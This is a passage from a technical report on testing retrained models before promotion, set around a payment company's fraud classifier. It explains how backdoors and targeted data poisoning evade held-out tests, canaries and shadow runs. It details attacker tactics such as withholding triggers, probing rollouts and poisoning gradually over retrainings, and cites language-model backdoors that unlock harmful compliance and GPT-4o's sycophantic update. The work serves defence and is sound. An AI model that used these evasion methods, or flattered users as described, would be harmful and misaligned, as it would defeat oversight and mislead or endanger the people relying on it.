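4. If an alarm trips, all the traffic returns to the old group. If none does, the rest of the traffic moves to the new one.
5. After a second baking period without alarms, the platform shuts down the old group.

In the sample settings, each baking period lasts 10 minutes. A candidate can go from answering its first live request to handling all traffic in little more than 10 minutes, and the platform removes the old servers about 10 minutes later. Until then, rollback is quick because the old model is still running and the platform only has to redirect traffic. After that, the team has to deploy the old version again.

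AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* gives two sample alarms. One responds to failed requests over 10-minute periods, and the other to an average response time above 100 milliseconds over five-minute periods. Teams can add their own alarms, but automatic rollback does not work if they set none. Like Uber's rollback thresholds, the sample alarms detect failing or slow servers, not wrong answers. Uber also monitors the distribution of scores and other signs of prediction quality, and in high-risk cases an alert can block a promotion.

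The alarms have to cover a short enough period to go off during the canary. Google advises against calculating a metric over a period longer than the canary. AWS's sample alarm for failed requests covers two 10-minute periods, while its sample canary lasts 10 minutes. A team that copied both settings might get no alarm until all the traffic had moved to the candidate.

The team also has to report the canary's results separately from those of the rest of the service. In Google's example, a new version that receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of its requests raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which can look like normal variation. Comparing the new version with the old one over the same hours makes the difference obvious. Google considers it risky to compare the whole service before and after the change, because customers may behave differently on weekdays and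 weekends.

User complaints are a poor substitute for a breakdown of results by subgroup. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to Anthropic's coding assistant. Each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, and users reported very different symptoms. The changes were to the product around the model, not its weights, but a retrained model that failed on a few subgroups could produce a similar mixture of complaints.

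Even with separate figures, a small canary can detect only large changes. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends a few hours to a day for this stage and describes the sample as big enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but too small for subtle effects. In the payment company's canary of 5,000 requests, a model that blocks 2% of transactions would block about 100, and chance would usually put the number between 80 and 120. A candidate that blocked 200 would stand out, but one with a true rate 10% higher than the production model's would block about 110, which is within the normal range.

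Unlike a shadow run, a canary rollout shows how people react to the model's decisions. Customers may complain about blocked payments, and investigators may overrule the model more often. Solozobov lists both as signs that can reveal falling performance before the labels arrive. These signs take days or weeks to develop, though, and a new company policy or a seasonal change in spending can produce the same pattern.

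### How long to wait for labels

The company could resolve many of the disagreements by waiting for correct labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives examples of such waits: a bank confirms fraud after a dispute, a doctor confirms a diagnosis after laboratory results, and a borrower may default months after the lender's decision.

Monitoring software can allow for the delay by evaluating predictions from earlier days. In an example from AWS's *Schedule model quality monitoring jobs*, labels start to arrive after one day and are complete after a week, so a job that runs on 9 January evaluates the predictions made between 1 and 8 January. The newest of these have only just begun to receive labels. If the payment company treats every undisputed transaction as legitimate, the model will look more accurate on the newest days than it is.

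Solozobov reports that payment companies commonly observe transactions for 120 days or more when evaluating fraud models. A company that retrains weekly would promote about 17 more candidates in that time, so it can't wait for complete labels before each promotion. It can use the pattern of earlier months to extrapolate from the disputes that arrive early. This works only if customers keep reporting fraud at the same speed and the early disputes are typical of the later ones.

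Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* treats this as a separate problem from delay, because whether a label arrives depends on the model's own decisions. During a shadow run, the production model determines which payments go through. When it blocks a payment that the candidate would have approved, there is no charge to dispute, so the company can't use disputes to learn which model was right. A backdoor that makes the candidate approve fraud produces this kind of disagreement.

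To get the missing labels, the company can either have investigators examine a random sample of blocked payments during the shadow run or wait for the canary. In the canary, the candidate's approvals take effect and a victim can dispute the charge, but only after the usual delay and after losing the money.

Monitoring without labels can fill only part of the gap. Solozobov tested a monitor that combined the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of the input features, and the model's uncertainty. He ran it on 590,540 online transactions, adding artificial changes to the data and simulating periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. The monitor detected changes in the inputs in every period. It failed when different transactions became fraudulent but the inputs stayed the same. The model was deliberately simple and the changes were artificial, so real systems may not match the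 perfect detection rate. The failure is more general, because an unchanged model gives the same outputs for the same inputs even if the correct answers change.

### Withholding the trigger

A longer canary is more likely to expose accidental faults because the requests that trigger them arrive whether or not a test is running. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, it has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in a canary of 5,000 requests. Doubling the canary to 10,000 requests raises the chance to 63%.

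A backdoor is different because the attacker decides when to use the trigger. The attacker can wait until the full rollout, after the shadow run and the canary, to send any triggered payments. Doubling the canary adds 5,000 ordinary transactions, and the chance that any of them carries the trigger by accident is only 0.5%. Sending a larger share of the traffic to the candidate has the same limitation. A clean canary is therefore little evidence that the model has no backdoor, even if the canary lasts long enough for every label to arrive.

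The attacker doesn't need inside knowledge of the rollout schedule. If the company promotes a new model every week, waiting a few days may be enough. A less patient attacker could try a few small payments that the production model would block. If the canary receives a random 5% of payments, the chance of three approvals in a row is only 1 in 8,000, so three approvals would strongly suggest that the rollout is complete. However, waiting is safer because failed attempts leave payments containing the trigger in the company's logs.

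Waiting has drawbacks for the attacker, though. If the company promotes a new model every seven days, the attacker has about a week to use the trigger, unless the next model also has the backdoor, as it may well if it is trained on the same poisoned transactions. An attacker who is still poisoning the data for future retrainings also has to keep sending triggered transactions. Some of these could appear among the shadow run's disagreements, and 200 cases with the same odd combination of field values would be much easier to notice than one.

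### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a common, visible fault can pass both offline and live tests. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed its tests.

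This involved several of OpenAI's own changes in combination, not poisoning. Each had looked beneficial individually, and one added a reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic much as a canary does, and the small number of users who were given the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and launched it.

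The live test was vulnerable because it measured user approval. People often like answers that agree with them, so approval could rise because of the fault that the test needed to catch. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same approval more precisely. The payment company has a similar problem if it judges a canary by how few customers complain about blocked payments, since a candidate that approves more fraud could reduce those complaints.

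The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The company later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

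OpenAI noticed the fault quickly because it affected ordinary conversations in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. A backdoor in the payment company's classifier would not affect ordinary customers' payments, so the first people to notice might be the owners of the stolen cards.

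## Why targeted poisoning leaves the results unchanged

An overall result such as accuracy is an average over every input in a test. A backdoor doesn't change this average because the test probably contains no input with the trigger. An attack on a subgroup usually affects the results for some test inputs, but too few to move the average by more than chance would.

### How far a targeted error moves the average

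Take two candidates that come from the same training recipe and the same data, except that one training set also includes the attacker's examples. Let q be the share of ordinary inputs that the attacker targets. For either candidate:

overall accuracy = q × accuracy on targeted inputs + (1 − q) × accuracy on all other inputs

Subtracting the clean candidate's accuracy from the poisoned candidate's gives the change, written Δ:

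Δ overall = q × Δ targeted + (1 − q) × Δ other

If the attack leaves the other inputs alone, the second term is zero, so:

change in overall accuracy = share of targeted inputs × change in accuracy on them

Jagielski and colleagues measure the same two changes as increases in error, calling the increase on targeted inputs the target damage and the increase on all other inputs the collateral damage. *Fragile Giants* (2024), a later study of attacks on subgroups, points out that keeping the collateral damage small helps the attacker avoid detection.

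In the payment company's case, the trigger occurs naturally in one transaction in a million, so q is 0.000001. Even if the poisoned candidate got every one of those transactions wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.0001 percentage points. It would actually get most of them right, because the backdoor makes it approve any transaction with the trigger, and most ordinary transactions are legitimate. If one in 200 is fraudulent, the candidate is 99.5% accurate on ordinary transactions that happen to carry the trigger, compared with 98% on the rest, so the backdoor could very slightly raise overall accuracy.

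### The chance that a test contains the trigger

Let p be the natural frequency of the trigger. A random transaction lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p. If the n transactions in a test are independent, all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance that the test contains the trigger at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When n × p is small, the result is close to n × p. The table applies the formula to the company's three random samples of traffic. It also shows the chance of finding a fraudulent transaction with the trigger, again assuming that one in 200 is fraudulent. The table includes results for a much more common trigger as well.

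| Test | Transactions | Contains the trigger | Contains a fraud with the trigger | Contains a trigger with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | 20,000 | 2% | 0.01% | 86% |
| Canary | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 39% |
| Shadow run | 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.5% | almost 100% |

The shadow run is unlikely to expose the poisoning, despite the 63% figure. The model correctly approves a legitimate payment with the trigger, so nobody has a reason to examine it. Only a fraudulent payment with the trigger would produce an error, and the chance that the shadow run contains one is 0.5%.

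A larger held-out set would not solve the problem at a reasonable cost. The company would need about 3 million labelled transactions, 150 times its present number, for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. It would need about 600 million for the same chance of including a fraud with the trigger.

The formula does not apply to the regression suite, which contains the trigger only if an engineer happened to include it. For the other tests, the formula can overstate the chance of including the trigger, since real transactions are not fully independent. If one shop's software produces the trigger's unusual combination of values, the examples arrive in bunches, and a test is more likely to miss all of them than their average frequency implies.

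The attacker also chooses p, the trigger's natural frequency. If the trigger is a combination of values that never occurs in ordinary data, p is zero, and no number of ordinary transactions will reveal it. However, a check on the incoming data can more easily detect values that nobody else sends, so the attacker may prefer a trigger that is rare but plausible.

### A subgroup that disappears in the average

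Suppose the attacker wants the candidate to block payments to a rival shop, which receives 0.05% of the company's transactions. The poisoning raises the error rate on those transactions from 2% to 80%. This lowers the candidate's overall accuracy by 0.05% of 78 points, or about 0.04 points, from 98% to 97.96%. The held-out test has a margin of error of at least 0.2 points. The number of test errors rises from about 400 to about 408, while chance alone typically moves it by 20 in either direction.

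The held-out set contains about 10 payments to the shop. A clean candidate would probably get all 10 right, while the poisoned one gets about eight wrong. If the true error rate were still 2%, the probability of eight or more errors would be about one in a trillion, so 10 examples are enough to expose the attack if the company reports this shop as a slice. The attack could easily go unnoticed in a broader slice. If the shop's country accounts for 2,000 held-out transactions, that slice has about 40 ordinary errors, and eight more could be chance.

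The attacker could instead want frauds at that shop to go through. This attack is harder to detect because it changes the model's answers only on fraudulent transactions. If one transaction in 200 is fraudulent, the 10 payments to the shop in the held-out set have about a 5% chance of including any fraud, so even testing the shop's payments separately would usually miss the attack.

### How training fits a separate rule

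The arithmetic holds only if a model can learn the attacker's rule without getting worse on other inputs. That depends on how much ordinary data resembles the poisoned examples and how flexible the model is.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training examples. In one week's 200,000 transactions, the trigger occurs naturally about 0.2 times, and the attacker adds 200 transactions that carry it. The attacker supplies only 0.1% of all the data but about 99.9% of the data with the trigger. A model that ignored the trigger would flag most of those 200 transactions as fraud and lose up to 0.1 percentage points of training accuracy. A model that approves transactions with the trigger avoids those errors and makes almost no new ones, because the trigger almost never appears in ordinary transactions.

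In a decision tree, the rule can stay separate from the rest of the model. The tree sorts transactions into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each group its most common label. A few extra questions can isolate the transactions with the trigger, and the rest of the tree can stay the same. A large neural network can do something similar without explicit branches, by changing its decision boundary in one small region and leaving it nearly unchanged elsewhere.

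A linear model is less flexible because it gives each field value a weight and adds the weights up. If the trigger combines two values that are each common, the model cannot single out the combination. It can only lower the fraud score of every transaction that has either value, which would let ordinary fraud through. The company could notice the missed fraud on the held-out set.

The company could limit a flexible model in a similar way, for example by requiring every group in the tree to contain at least 500 transactions. The attacker's 200 would then share a group with at least 300 others. But this would also make it harder for the model to learn a new type of fraud from its first 200 cases, and learning new types of fraud early is one of the main reasons for retraining every week.

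Jagielski and colleagues compared small and large models on CIFAR-10 (images of objects), UTKFace (faces) and IMDB (film reviews). They divided each dataset into about 100 groups of similar examples and added mislabelled examples to one group at a time. The table gives the average result for the five worst-affected groups when the number of poisoned examples equalled the size of the group.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without poisoning | Increase in error inside the group | Increase in error outside it |
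|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | small | 80.3% | 32.7 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | large | 86.3% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace | small | 84.6% | 13.2 points | 0.3 points |
| UTKFace | large | 96.3% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| IMDB | small | 88.9% | 2.9 points | −0.3 points |
| IMDB | large | 91.3% | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

On every dataset, the large model was more accurate without poisoning and suffered more damage inside the targeted group. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models learn more boundaries specific to particular subgroups, but they did not test this directly. The figures are for the five worst-affected groups, picked after the attack, so an attacker who had to choose a group in advance would do less damage on average.

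Another of their results fits the same explanation, that a model can more easily learn a new rule for examples it already separates from the rest. On CIFAR-10, error in the five worst-hit groups rose by an average of 18.7 points when the groups were formed from the raw images, and by 32.7 points when they were formed from the internal representation in the small model's last layer. Groups that people define by features such as age or education were usually less vulnerable than groups found in the model's representation, so test slices based on such features may miss the easiest targets.

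Jagielski and colleagues also prove a result about an idealised learner that decides the answer for each subgroup using only that subgroup's examples. If the smallest subgroup makes up a share q of the N training examples, an attack needs fewer than 2qN poisoned examples to change the learned model with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−qN/2). If the rival shop were the payment company's smallest subgroup, q would be 0.0005 and N would be 200,000, so fewer than 200 poisoned transactions would be enough, with near certainty. The attack works because a learner that follows the majority in a subgroup changes its answer there once false labels outnumber true ones.

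Real models depart from this ideal. Even with twice as many poisoned examples as the group contained, no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy, and some groups were hard to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* found that vulnerability still varied widely between subgroups in census data, even with more advanced attacks, which can alter the features as well as the labels. The proof covers only automatic defences. A carefully labelled validation set could expose an attack, but the team would need to know which subgroups to include.

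### Measurements on small classifiers

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured clean accuracy and attack success on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They trained three types of classifier on 8,000 images from each collection and tested them on 2,000. Two were linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), and the third was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

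In the backdoor experiments, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images had a small white square in one corner and a false label. The attack succeeded on 96.67% to 100% of test images with the square. On MNIST, accuracy on ordinary images never changed by more than 1.15 percentage points. The clearest case was the random forest with 5% of its training data poisoned. Its accuracy on ordinary digits rose from 94.75% to 94.80%, but it misclassified every image with the square in the way the attacker wanted.

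Accuracy measured on 2,000 images has a margin of error of about one to two points at 95% confidence, so most of these changes are too small to interpret. The experiment also used a single random seed, so it cannot separate the effect of the poison from ordinary variation between training runs. Neither limitation weakens the main result, because attack success rates close to 100% are far outside any margin of error.

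The two linear models also learned the backdoor almost perfectly, despite being less flexible. This is probably because the corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black, so a linear model can put a large weight on those pixels without affecting its answers on ordinary digits. A flexible model is therefore unnecessary when the trigger uses a feature that ordinary data leave empty. In a payment record, an optional field that almost nobody fills in could be such a feature.

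The poisoning rates are much higher than the payment company's 0.1%, so we cannot tell from these results whether 200 transactions would be enough. Jagielski and colleagues studied tabular data, which is closer to the company's problem. They attacked subgroups of a census dataset, on which a very small neural network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With an average of about 45 poisoned examples per group, error in the five worst groups rose by an average of 36.7 points. These attacks change the model's answers for a subgroup without using a trigger, but they show that a small number of examples can seriously damage a model that uses ordinary record fields.

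### Measurements on language models

In the largest of these experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each size on an amount of text suited to it, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the researchers repeated every combination with three random seeds.

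The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers tested each model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger indicated a successful attack. All 48 models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents showed increases of over 200, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text.

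A separate experiment tested whether a backdoor affects ordinary benchmarks. The researchers used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the switch-to-German backdoor described earlier. Near the end of training, they added five batches of poisoned text, followed by 995 clean batches. Across eight standard benchmarks, the clean and poisoned models differed by at most one point, on a test of logical reasoning. The researchers' score for the clean model on that test differed from the published one by 1.5 points, so repeating the evaluation changed the score more than adding the poison did. However, they compared only one poisoned model, and the clean batches had already weakened its backdoor.

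The poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy, so a defender who tried phrases similar to the trigger soon after the poisoning might have seen some unexpected German. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly as the model trained on more clean text, so this clue disappeared while the backdoor was still present.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to it. They then compared this model with the original and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples, using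 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered both models' scores, partly because the new examples contained no multiple-choice questions and the models often failed to answer with a letter. The poisoned model scored higher than the clean one on all three benchmarks, possibly because its training data were more varied. A promotion gate that compared each model with the original would reject both, but a team that compared the two fine-tuned models and kept the higher-scoring one would choose the model with the backdoor.

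In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. This would be expected if the trigger creates a region of its own, because adding ordinary examples without the trigger adds no evidence against the attacker's rule. But defenders can't rely on the number staying the same. In another test, changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of examples alters the model, moved the number needed from 20 to 90.

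The share of poisoned examples seems to matter more when no trigger separates them from the clean ones. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on hospital notes paired with either normal or harmful answers. The models then gave harmful answers to ordinary patient notes, and did so more often as the share of harmful examples rose. For some kinds of advice, the rate levelled off only when harmful examples made up about three quarters of the data. The clean and harmful examples concerned the same kinds of patients, so every clean example trained the models against giving the harmful answers.

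The medical experiment also shows that a general benchmark can miss a large change in behavior. GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean examples recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients, while the poisoned version did so for 20.4%. Recommendations of a dangerous drug combination rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. On three benchmarks of medical knowledge, the poisoned models scored between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher than the clean ones. Yang and colleagues describe the two groups' scores as similar.

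Some of the general scores probably did fall. The 6.5-point gap is about three times the standard error of the difference, and a 3.7-point gap on another benchmark is nearly four times its standard error. Each version was trained only once, however, so it is unclear whether the harmful answers caused the drops. The attack needed no trigger, so a much simpler test, a few regression cases about vaccination, would have exposed it immediately.

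A general score can also improve while an attack succeeds. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) studied targeted poisoning of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Attack success on the targeted task rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the data were poisoned. Benchmark scores remained stable as the share of poisoned data increased, and they stayed higher than before this training, so a gate that compared the new model with the old one would record an improvement. Larger models had higher scores and were also easier to attack, consistent with the image and text results of Jagielski and colleagues.

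A backdoor can also fade without any change in the clean-data metrics. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened their backdoors, and in one fine-tuning experiment it reduced attack success almost to zero. Training the models to answer German questions in English, which directly countered the unwanted behaviour, weakened the backdoors faster. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought attack success below 30%. Later training may therefore be able to remove a backdoor, but these models had high clean accuracy both when the backdoor worked and after it had faded, so a team that checked only clean accuracy could not tell whether the backdoor still worked.

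### When clean-data metrics do move

Several of the same studies support the objection that poisoning often lowers ordinary accuracy and that a careful team would notice. Khan and Abusaqer also tested label flipping, in which randomly chosen training images receive a wrong label. When 20% of the labels were wrong, logistic regression lost 7.05 points of accuracy on MNIST. These errors affect inputs everywhere, so q is close to 1 and nearly all of the damage appears in the average accuracy.

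Backdoors can also lower average accuracy. With 20% of the Fashion-MNIST training images poisoned, the linear SVM's accuracy fell 3.3 points, from 76.65% to 73.35%. A gate with a tolerance of one or two points would have rejected that model. Clothing fills more of the picture than a digit does, so the corner pixels probably carry some useful information, part of which a linear model loses when it relies on those pixels for the backdoor. The poisoned images also replaced clean ones, so the classifier had a fifth fewer correct examples to learn from.

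The attacker could have avoided most of this loss. With 5% of the images poisoned instead of 20%, the same SVM lost only half a point of accuracy, while the attack success rate stayed at 99.3%. Tests with large amounts of poison are therefore a poor guide to what a careful attacker would do, particularly one who expects the company to compare accuracy before promoting a model.

Small collateral damage can lower overall accuracy more than the intended damage does. In the large CIFAR-10 model, error rose by 61.6 points inside the targeted group and 1.3 points outside it. Each of the 100 groups contained about 1% of the images, so the full formula gives a fall of about 0.6 points from the targeted images and 1.3 points from all the others. About two thirds of the fall in overall accuracy would come from images the attacker did not mean to affect. A held-out test that catches such an attack does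 so mostly because the attack was imprecise. Such tests are still useful because they force attackers to use small, well-separated changes, which may also be less reliable.

The experiments compare models trained with and without the poison, but the person who approves a promotion at the payment company has no clean version of the candidate. The company compares this week's candidate with last week's production model. The two models' training data differ for legitimate reasons, and random variation in training adds further differences. A fall of 0.3 points could be caused by collateral damage from the poison, a change in customers' behaviour or the random seed.

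A stable score is weak evidence that the training data hasn't been poisoned, even crudely. When 20% of the Fashion-MNIST training labels were wrong, the random forest's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The votes of its 100 trees can outweigh many random errors. This robustness is useful, but it also makes wrong labels hard to detect from the score.

The attacker can also check the clean-data metrics before the company does. This requires only ordinary data and a substitute model similar to the company's, and Jagielski and colleagues assume the attacker has both. The attacker could then discard any set of poisoned examples that noticeably lowered the substitute's accuracy. The substitute will not match the company's model exactly. When the researchers chose their target groups on CIFAR-10 using a different type of model from the one under attack, the increase in error inside most groups dropped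 to about 15 or 16 points, but the increase outside them stayed at or below two points.

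## What changes when the gate runs at every retraining

The payment company promotes a model about 52 times a year, and each promoted model becomes the standard for judging the next one. A poisoned model that passes once therefore affects later tests as well as live payments. The attacker can also work slowly over many retrainings and try again whenever an attempt fails.

### A production model that is already poisoned

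Suppose the backdoor entered the production model three months ago and the attacker still sends 200 triggered transactions a week. This week's candidate learns the same rule, so both models approve transactions with the trigger. The backdoor therefore adds no churn or negative flips, and accuracy stays the same. Claim A is only that the candidate is no worse than the production model, and that is true here.

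Comparing two models can reveal the backdoor only when one of them lacks it, which happens in the week it arrives and the week it disappears. If the held-out set comes from the same stream as the training data, it contains about 20 of the attacker's transactions, all labelled legitimate. In the week the backdoor arrives, the production model flags most of them as fraud and the candidate approves them. According to the labels, these are positive flips, or improvements, so a reviewer who reads only the negative flips won't see them. In the week the backdoor disappears, such transactions become negative flips. An investigator might then notice their odd field values, but the gate might also reject the clean candidate for losing 0.1 points. Reading some of the positive flips every week takes little effort and gives the company a chance to notice the backdoor when it arrives.

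### Poisoning in small steps

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, measured what an attacker gains by spreading the poisoning over several retrainings. They studied a detector for internet backbone traffic that uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic varies, and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them. Before flooding a victim with traffic, the attacker sends extra traffic, which the paper calls chaff, along the same route. The chaff makes traffic on that route more variable, so the retrained detector accepts larger surges as normal.

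Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. One week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased that share to 28%. The attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach 50% in a single week.

In the slow version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker adds a little more chaff each week. The operators retrain the detector weekly and discard measurements that the current detector flags. As the detector becomes more tolerant, more chaff gets into the next week's training data. When the chaff raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of attacks after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. The detector discarded about 5% of the chaff when traffic grew by 5% a week or less. At 15%, it discarded more at first, but the rate fell to about the same level after a month.

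Rubinstein and colleagues tested the slow attack on simulated weeks of traffic because their real traffic varied too much for the detector to work consistently from one week to the next. They consider the simulated traffic an easy case for the detector, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. Their numbers don't apply to a fraud classifier, which learns from labels rather than from a model of normal traffic. But the same feedback between one version's mistakes and the next version's training data can occur there, and the attack on the Italian bank's fraud detector relied on it.

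Some detectors are harder to poison than others. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the usual measure of variation in PCA with one less sensitive to outliers, poisoning had little effect. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) argue that the neural-network detectors they studied, which monitor industrial control systems and keep learning while in use, are robust to poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on what an attacker can achieve against a simpler detector, including when the attacker controls only part of the traffic.

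### Weekly tolerances and a fixed reference model

A promotion gate that compares each candidate only with the previous model can allow a large decline in small steps. Suppose the payment company accepts a candidate if its accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the production model's. If every weekly candidate is 0.1 points less accurate than the last, accuracy falls by 52 × 0.1 = 5.2 points in a year, from 98% to 92.8%. On 20,000 held-out transactions, errors rise from 400 to 1,440 over the year, but the first step adds only 20, which is within the normal variation between two models.

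The company can detect the decline by keeping an old model as a fixed reference and running it on the same transactions as the candidate. The table assumes that the reference still scores 98% and that the company investigates any candidate more than 0.5 points below it.

| Week | Candidate's accuracy | Change from last week's model | Change from the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | −0.1 points | −0.1 points | pass |
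| 5 | 97.5% | −0.1 points | −0.5 points | pass |
| 6 | 97.4% | −0.1 points | −0.6 points | investigate |
| 26 | 95.4% | −0.1 points | −2.6 points | investigate |
| 52 | 92.8% | −0.1 points | −5.2 points | investigate |

In practice, the reference gets worse as fraud changes. If it has dropped to 95% on current transactions by week 52, the candidate is only 2.2 points behind. The company therefore has to replace the reference periodically, and each time it accepts any decline that has already happened. With a new reference every 13 weeks, the gate permits a decline of 0.5 points a quarter, or 2 points a year. Also testing both models on an older test set would help separate poisoning from ordinary change, although reusing that set weakens its guarantees.

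Accuracy on a small subgroup can still fall a long way without breaking either limit. Suppose the attacker targets 0.5% of transactions. The weekly tolerance of 0.1 points lets accuracy on that subgroup fall by 20 points a week, because 0.5% of 20 is 0.1. Within five weeks, the model could be wrong about every transaction in the subgroup, while overall accuracy would be only 0.49 points below the reference. Only a comparison on a slice that matched the attacker's target would detect this.

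A reference model from before the attack also helps when the production model is already poisoned. If the attacker is still sending triggered transactions during the shadow run, the reference flags most of them while the candidate and the production model approve them. The reference is outdated, so it also disagrees with the newer models on many ordinary transactions, but the unusual field values that the triggered transactions share would help the company pick them out.

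### Attacks on systems that learn from users

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's experience with abuse, describes at least four large attempts to influence Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Groups of spammers reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to accept it. Bursztein does not say how much spam got through as a result.

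He recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic (a shadow deployment) and requiring it to classify a curated set of attacks and normal messages correctly (a regression suite). These checks suit an attack that tries to shift how the filter treats spam in general. Four attempts in a few months also suggest that a gate should be designed for attackers who return after a failure.

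Another case involved VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share the results. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes it using a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had used a code-altering tool to produce many variants of one ransomware file. Some of the variants could not run, but security tools still classified them as the same ransomware. The researchers noticed that every file had the same compile time, a mistake that a more careful attacker could avoid.

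In the McAfee case, the examples of real ransomware were polluted. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues instead got antivirus products to label harmless Android apps as malware by adding small malicious patterns to them. A detector trained on those labels would learn the mistakes. The payment company's labels, which depend on disputes, have a similar weakness.

The security company Trend Micro submitted a more recent MITRE ATLAS entry on data poisoning against a model hosted in a cloud container. Trend Micro presents it as part of a shift towards attacks on the infrastructure around AI models, a different route from feeding a system bad examples through its users.

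### What an attacker can learn from promotions

An attacker could use small triggered payments to learn both when a rollout is complete and whether the poison passed the gate. If the payments fail week after week, the attacker can change the number of poisoned transactions or make them look more ordinary.

An attacker can learn from even one yes-or-no answer a week. Suppose the gate rejected a candidate whenever the training data contained more than some fixed number of poisoned transactions, between 1 and 1,024. The attacker could find that number in 10 weeks by halving the remaining range each week. Random variation between training runs would slow this down, because the same amount of poison might pass one week and fail the next.

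That variation can also help the attacker. If the gate rejects 90% of poisoned candidates and each week is independent, an attacker who tries every week has a 52% chance of getting at least one through within seven weeks, and a 99.6% chance within a year. The attacker may not have to send more transactions, because if the company rejects a candidate but leaves the poisoned examples in its training data, the next scheduled retraining is another attempt. The company should find out why a candidate failed before it retrains on the same data.

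Bursztein advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible, delay it, and limit how often anyone can probe the system. His advice is about attackers who test inputs against a classifier, but the same reasoning applies to promoting a retrained model. The payment company could avoid announcing new versions and vary the day it releases them. It can't hide whether it approves a payment, so these measures only slow the attacker down.

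### How long a backdoor lasts

An attacker who poisons the data once needs the backdoor to survive later retraining, and its survival depends partly on how the company trains the model. If the company trains each candidate from scratch on the latest 12 weeks of data, 200 poisoned transactions stay in the training data for 12 retrainings and then drop out. If each candidate starts from the production model's weights instead, the backdoor can outlast the data that created it, but new clean examples may weaken it.

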